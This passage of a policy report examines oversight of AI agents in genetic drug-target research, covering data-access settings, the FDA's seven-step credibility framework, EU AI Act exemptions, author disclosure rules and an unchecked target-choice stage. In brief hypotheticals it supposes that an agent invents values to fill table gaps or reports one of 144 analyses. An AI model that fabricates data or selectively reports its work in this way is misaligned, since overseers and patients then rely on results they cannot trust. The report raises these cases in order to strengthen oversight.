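| Local execution, on the institution's own computers | Participant-level data | The institution has to secure the data and run the model itself |
| Secure research environment, run for the data holder | Participant-level data, if the holder admits the model | The holder decides which software may enter and which results may leave |
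| Summary statistics | Totals and effect sizes for groups | Nobody can redefine the cohort or adjust for another variable |

AI-HOPE, for example, runs a Llama model locally, on the researcher's own computer. The main expense of running an agent locally is security. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, since January 2025 anyone requesting NIH's controlled data has had to attest that their institution meets a much stricter federal cybersecurity standard than before.

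Running analyses locally is also becoming impossible for some of the largest datasets. A federal audit recommended that NIH's All of Us programme block downloads of participant-level data, and NIH agreed, according to FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026). After a security incident, UK Biobank accepted similar advice, including advice to remove data that researchers had already exported, as reported in Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. In July 2026 the UK Department of Health and Social Care published its expectations for access to genomic data in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*.

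That leaves secure environments, which might not allow agents. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from many long-running British health studies, does not let them bring in pre-trained models or take out any AI model. Every large language model is pre-trained, so an agent based on one can't currently work there. The agent could instead write code outside the environment, using the column names and a made-up table, and a researcher could then run the code inside and export only the totals.

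Someone also has to check those totals, because a table that shows one carrier of a rare variant admitted to a small hospital could reveal who that person is. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank's platform seems to lack such checks and has had no independent assessment of whether it meets the usual standard for secure environments.

Summary statistics are the easiest data to use with a commercial model, and they are enough for a GWAS lookup, Mendelian randomisation or colocalisation. They can't show whether carriers of the variant near X go longer before a hospital admission, unless somebody has already calculated that. They also carry a small privacy risk. Homer and colleagues (2008) showed in *PLoS Genetics* that someone who has a person's genotype can sometimes tell whether that person was in a study group, by adding up tiny differences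 in allele frequency across many variants. If everyone in the group has disease Y, this reveals the person's diagnosis. NIH's 2025 proposal nevertheless gives genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need controls.

### The FDA's seven steps

A data-access committee decides who may use the data but does not check the resulting findings. The FDA examines the evidence for drugs, but only from a certain stage. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, gives seven steps for judging whether an AI model's output is credible enough for a stated purpose. The draft covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and explicitly excludes drug discovery.

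No final version appears to have come out by mid-November 2026, and even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told her it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. Under a recent executive order, the FDA (2026) now lists its AI resources under "super intelligence", so readers looking for a final version may need to search for that term.

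Suppose the agent has built a score from 12 variants near X, and the sponsor wants to enrol only patients who score above a cut-off. The first step is to state the question: "Which patients with disease Y are likely enough to benefit from the X inhibitor to enter the trial?" The second is to define the context of use, which covers what the model does and what other evidence will be considered. In this trial, the score alone determines whether an otherwise eligible patient can enrol.

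The third step is to rate the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both the influence and the seriousness are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of a drug are, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model has little influence, so the risk is medium.

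The 12-variant score has high influence. The consequence of a wrong score depends partly on the drug's side effects, which patients could suffer for no benefit. A worthless score could also keep the drug from people it would help. If the drug works equally well in everyone but the FDA approves it only for the 30% of patients who score high, the other 70% will miss out. The sponsor could reduce the score's influence by enrolling everyone and using it only to group patients for the analysis.

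In the fourth step, the sponsor writes a plan that describes the model, its development data, how it was trained and how it will be tested. The data should be relevant, with enough representative participants, and reliable, which the FDA defines as accurate, complete and traceable. High-risk models need stricter performance criteria. For the score, one criterion might be that the drug's advantage over placebo in an earlier trial was larger among patients above the cut-off. The sponsor would have to set that cut-off before looking at the results.

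An agent complicates this step because two models are involved, the language model that found the 12 variants and the formula that selects the patients. A sponsor might describe only the formula, since its output decides who enrols. But if the agent also used old records to label which patients had responded, any mistakes it made are now in the formula's training data. The plan should therefore include an expert check of those labels and state how many other markers the agent tried.

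The sponsor then carries out the plan (step five), documents the results and any deviations (step six), and decides whether the model is adequate for its purpose (step seven). If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence to rely less on the model, improve or retest the model, add safeguards, or abandon that use. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff early.

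The draft also covers maintenance, because a model's performance can change with new data. The 12-variant formula is fixed, but a different genotyping method could change its results. A language model that read each patient's records to judge eligibility would need closer monitoring, since its provider might replace it during the trial.

### From the trial to approval and treatment

The FDA can approve a drug only if adequate and well-controlled investigations provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Since 1997 the law has let the agency accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) explains. An agent's finding can't replace the trial, but a sponsor could offer an agent's analysis of gene X as part of the confirmatory evidence, and the seven steps would then apply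 to that analysis. The FDA revised its draft guidance on substantial evidence in 2026 and took comments until 22 September.

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. They include a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, documented data, staff from several disciplines and maintenance over the model's lifetime. Most of these also appear in the FDA's draft. The law firm McGuireWoods says the principles are not formal guidance but probably indicate what both agencies will require later. They cover laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, so they do not specifically address the choice of a drug target either.

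If an agent advises doctors on whom to treat with the X inhibitor, the software may count as a medical device. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including agents. It suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the paper sets no requirements.

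### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions.

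An agent that a university builds and uses only to look for drug targets falls under the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the Act. The commercial language model inside it generally does not, because its developer sells it for many purposes, so the developer still has duties under the Act. The exemption also ends when software is used outside research. If a company sells a program that reads patients' genotypes and recommends the X inhibitor, the program will probably be a medical device. The Act treats AI in devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

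Software that chooses trial participants serves research but also affects patients in clinics, so a sponsor could reasonably argue for or against the Act's research exemption. The Act would not apply to a laboratory test for a single variant, even if an agent discovered the variant, because the test is not an AI system.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as some decisions about access to public services, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

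### What authors have to disclose

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which tells journals to require authors to disclose AI use at submission and to describe any use in data collection or analysis in the methods section. An AI system can't be an author, and people remain responsible for the whole paper. *Science* also asks for the tool's version and the full prompt. This is a lot of material for an agent, since each tool result becomes part of the next prompt.

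In the United States, disclosing AI use is also a matter of research integrity. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* (2026) summarises guidance that the federal Office of Research Integrity published in August 2026 for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Researchers must name every generative AI tool they used, explain how they used it and verify the results. Undisclosed use in producing or processing data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct, which requires a significant departure from accepted practice that was intentional, knowing or reckless. An honest error that nobody noticed would not qualify. But a scientist who publishes values that an agent invented to fill gaps in a table, without checking them, might have to argue that this wasn't reckless.

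Reporting guidelines tell authors in more detail what a paper should contain. Three are relevant to language models in medicine:

| Guideline | What it covers | What it mostly leaves out for research agents |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale tests of AI decision support with clinicians and patients, including errors and how people used the advice | Everything before the system reaches a clinic |
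| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies that develop or test language models for health care, including prompts, versions and human oversight | The sequence of tool calls and the analyses that the agent abandoned |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN (2025) | Clinical studies of generative models, including data, evaluation and reproducibility | What agents passed to one another, and what was lost |

None of the three checklists focuses on an agent that chooses its own databases and statistical tests. An author could probably complete all three without revealing that the agent had tried 144 analyses of gene X and reported one. Journals could fix this by asking for the number of analyses, the database releases and the decisions that a person approved. The separate rules on AI in systematic reviews do not cover an agent's original analyses.

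### The stage that no outside body checks

| Stage | Who checks from outside | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Use of participants' data | The data holder, such as NIH or UK Biobank | Who will use the data and for what |
| Choice of a target | Nobody, as a rule | Nothing |
| First trial in people | A regulator and an ethics committee | The risks to participants and the trial's design |
| Approval | A regulator | Whether the drug works and is safe enough |
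| Publication | A journal and its reviewers | The paper, if the team writes one |

A company that chooses a drug target because of an agent's finding does not have to show the analysis to anyone. Grant reviewers may assess an academic team's proposal, but they seldom rerun the analysis behind it. Regulators first see a drug against that target after the company has worked on it for years, and their review before the first trial concentrates on toxicity and dosing. A false genetic finding can therefore go undetected until patients have taken the drug. Regulators also never see the targets that an agent wrongly rejected.

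There are good reasons not to add an approval step for choosing drug targets. Mistakes at this stage are still far from any patient. Companies would have to reveal their targets to outsiders, perhaps before they had filed patents. A regulator would also need enough geneticists and statisticians to review thousands of findings, most of which would never lead to a drug. Scientists have always been free to choose targets on weak evidence, and some of those choices turned out well.

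A check makes more sense when a finding first affects patients. If an agent's marker determines who can enter a trial, the ethics committee and the regulator could ask for the provenance record, the number of analyses the agent ran and a replication by a separate team. This would add little work to an application the sponsor already has to prepare, and it would not affect early research. It would miss targets that an agent wrongly rejected, so a research funder could pay laboratories to test a small random sample of rejected targets and publish how many merited further study.
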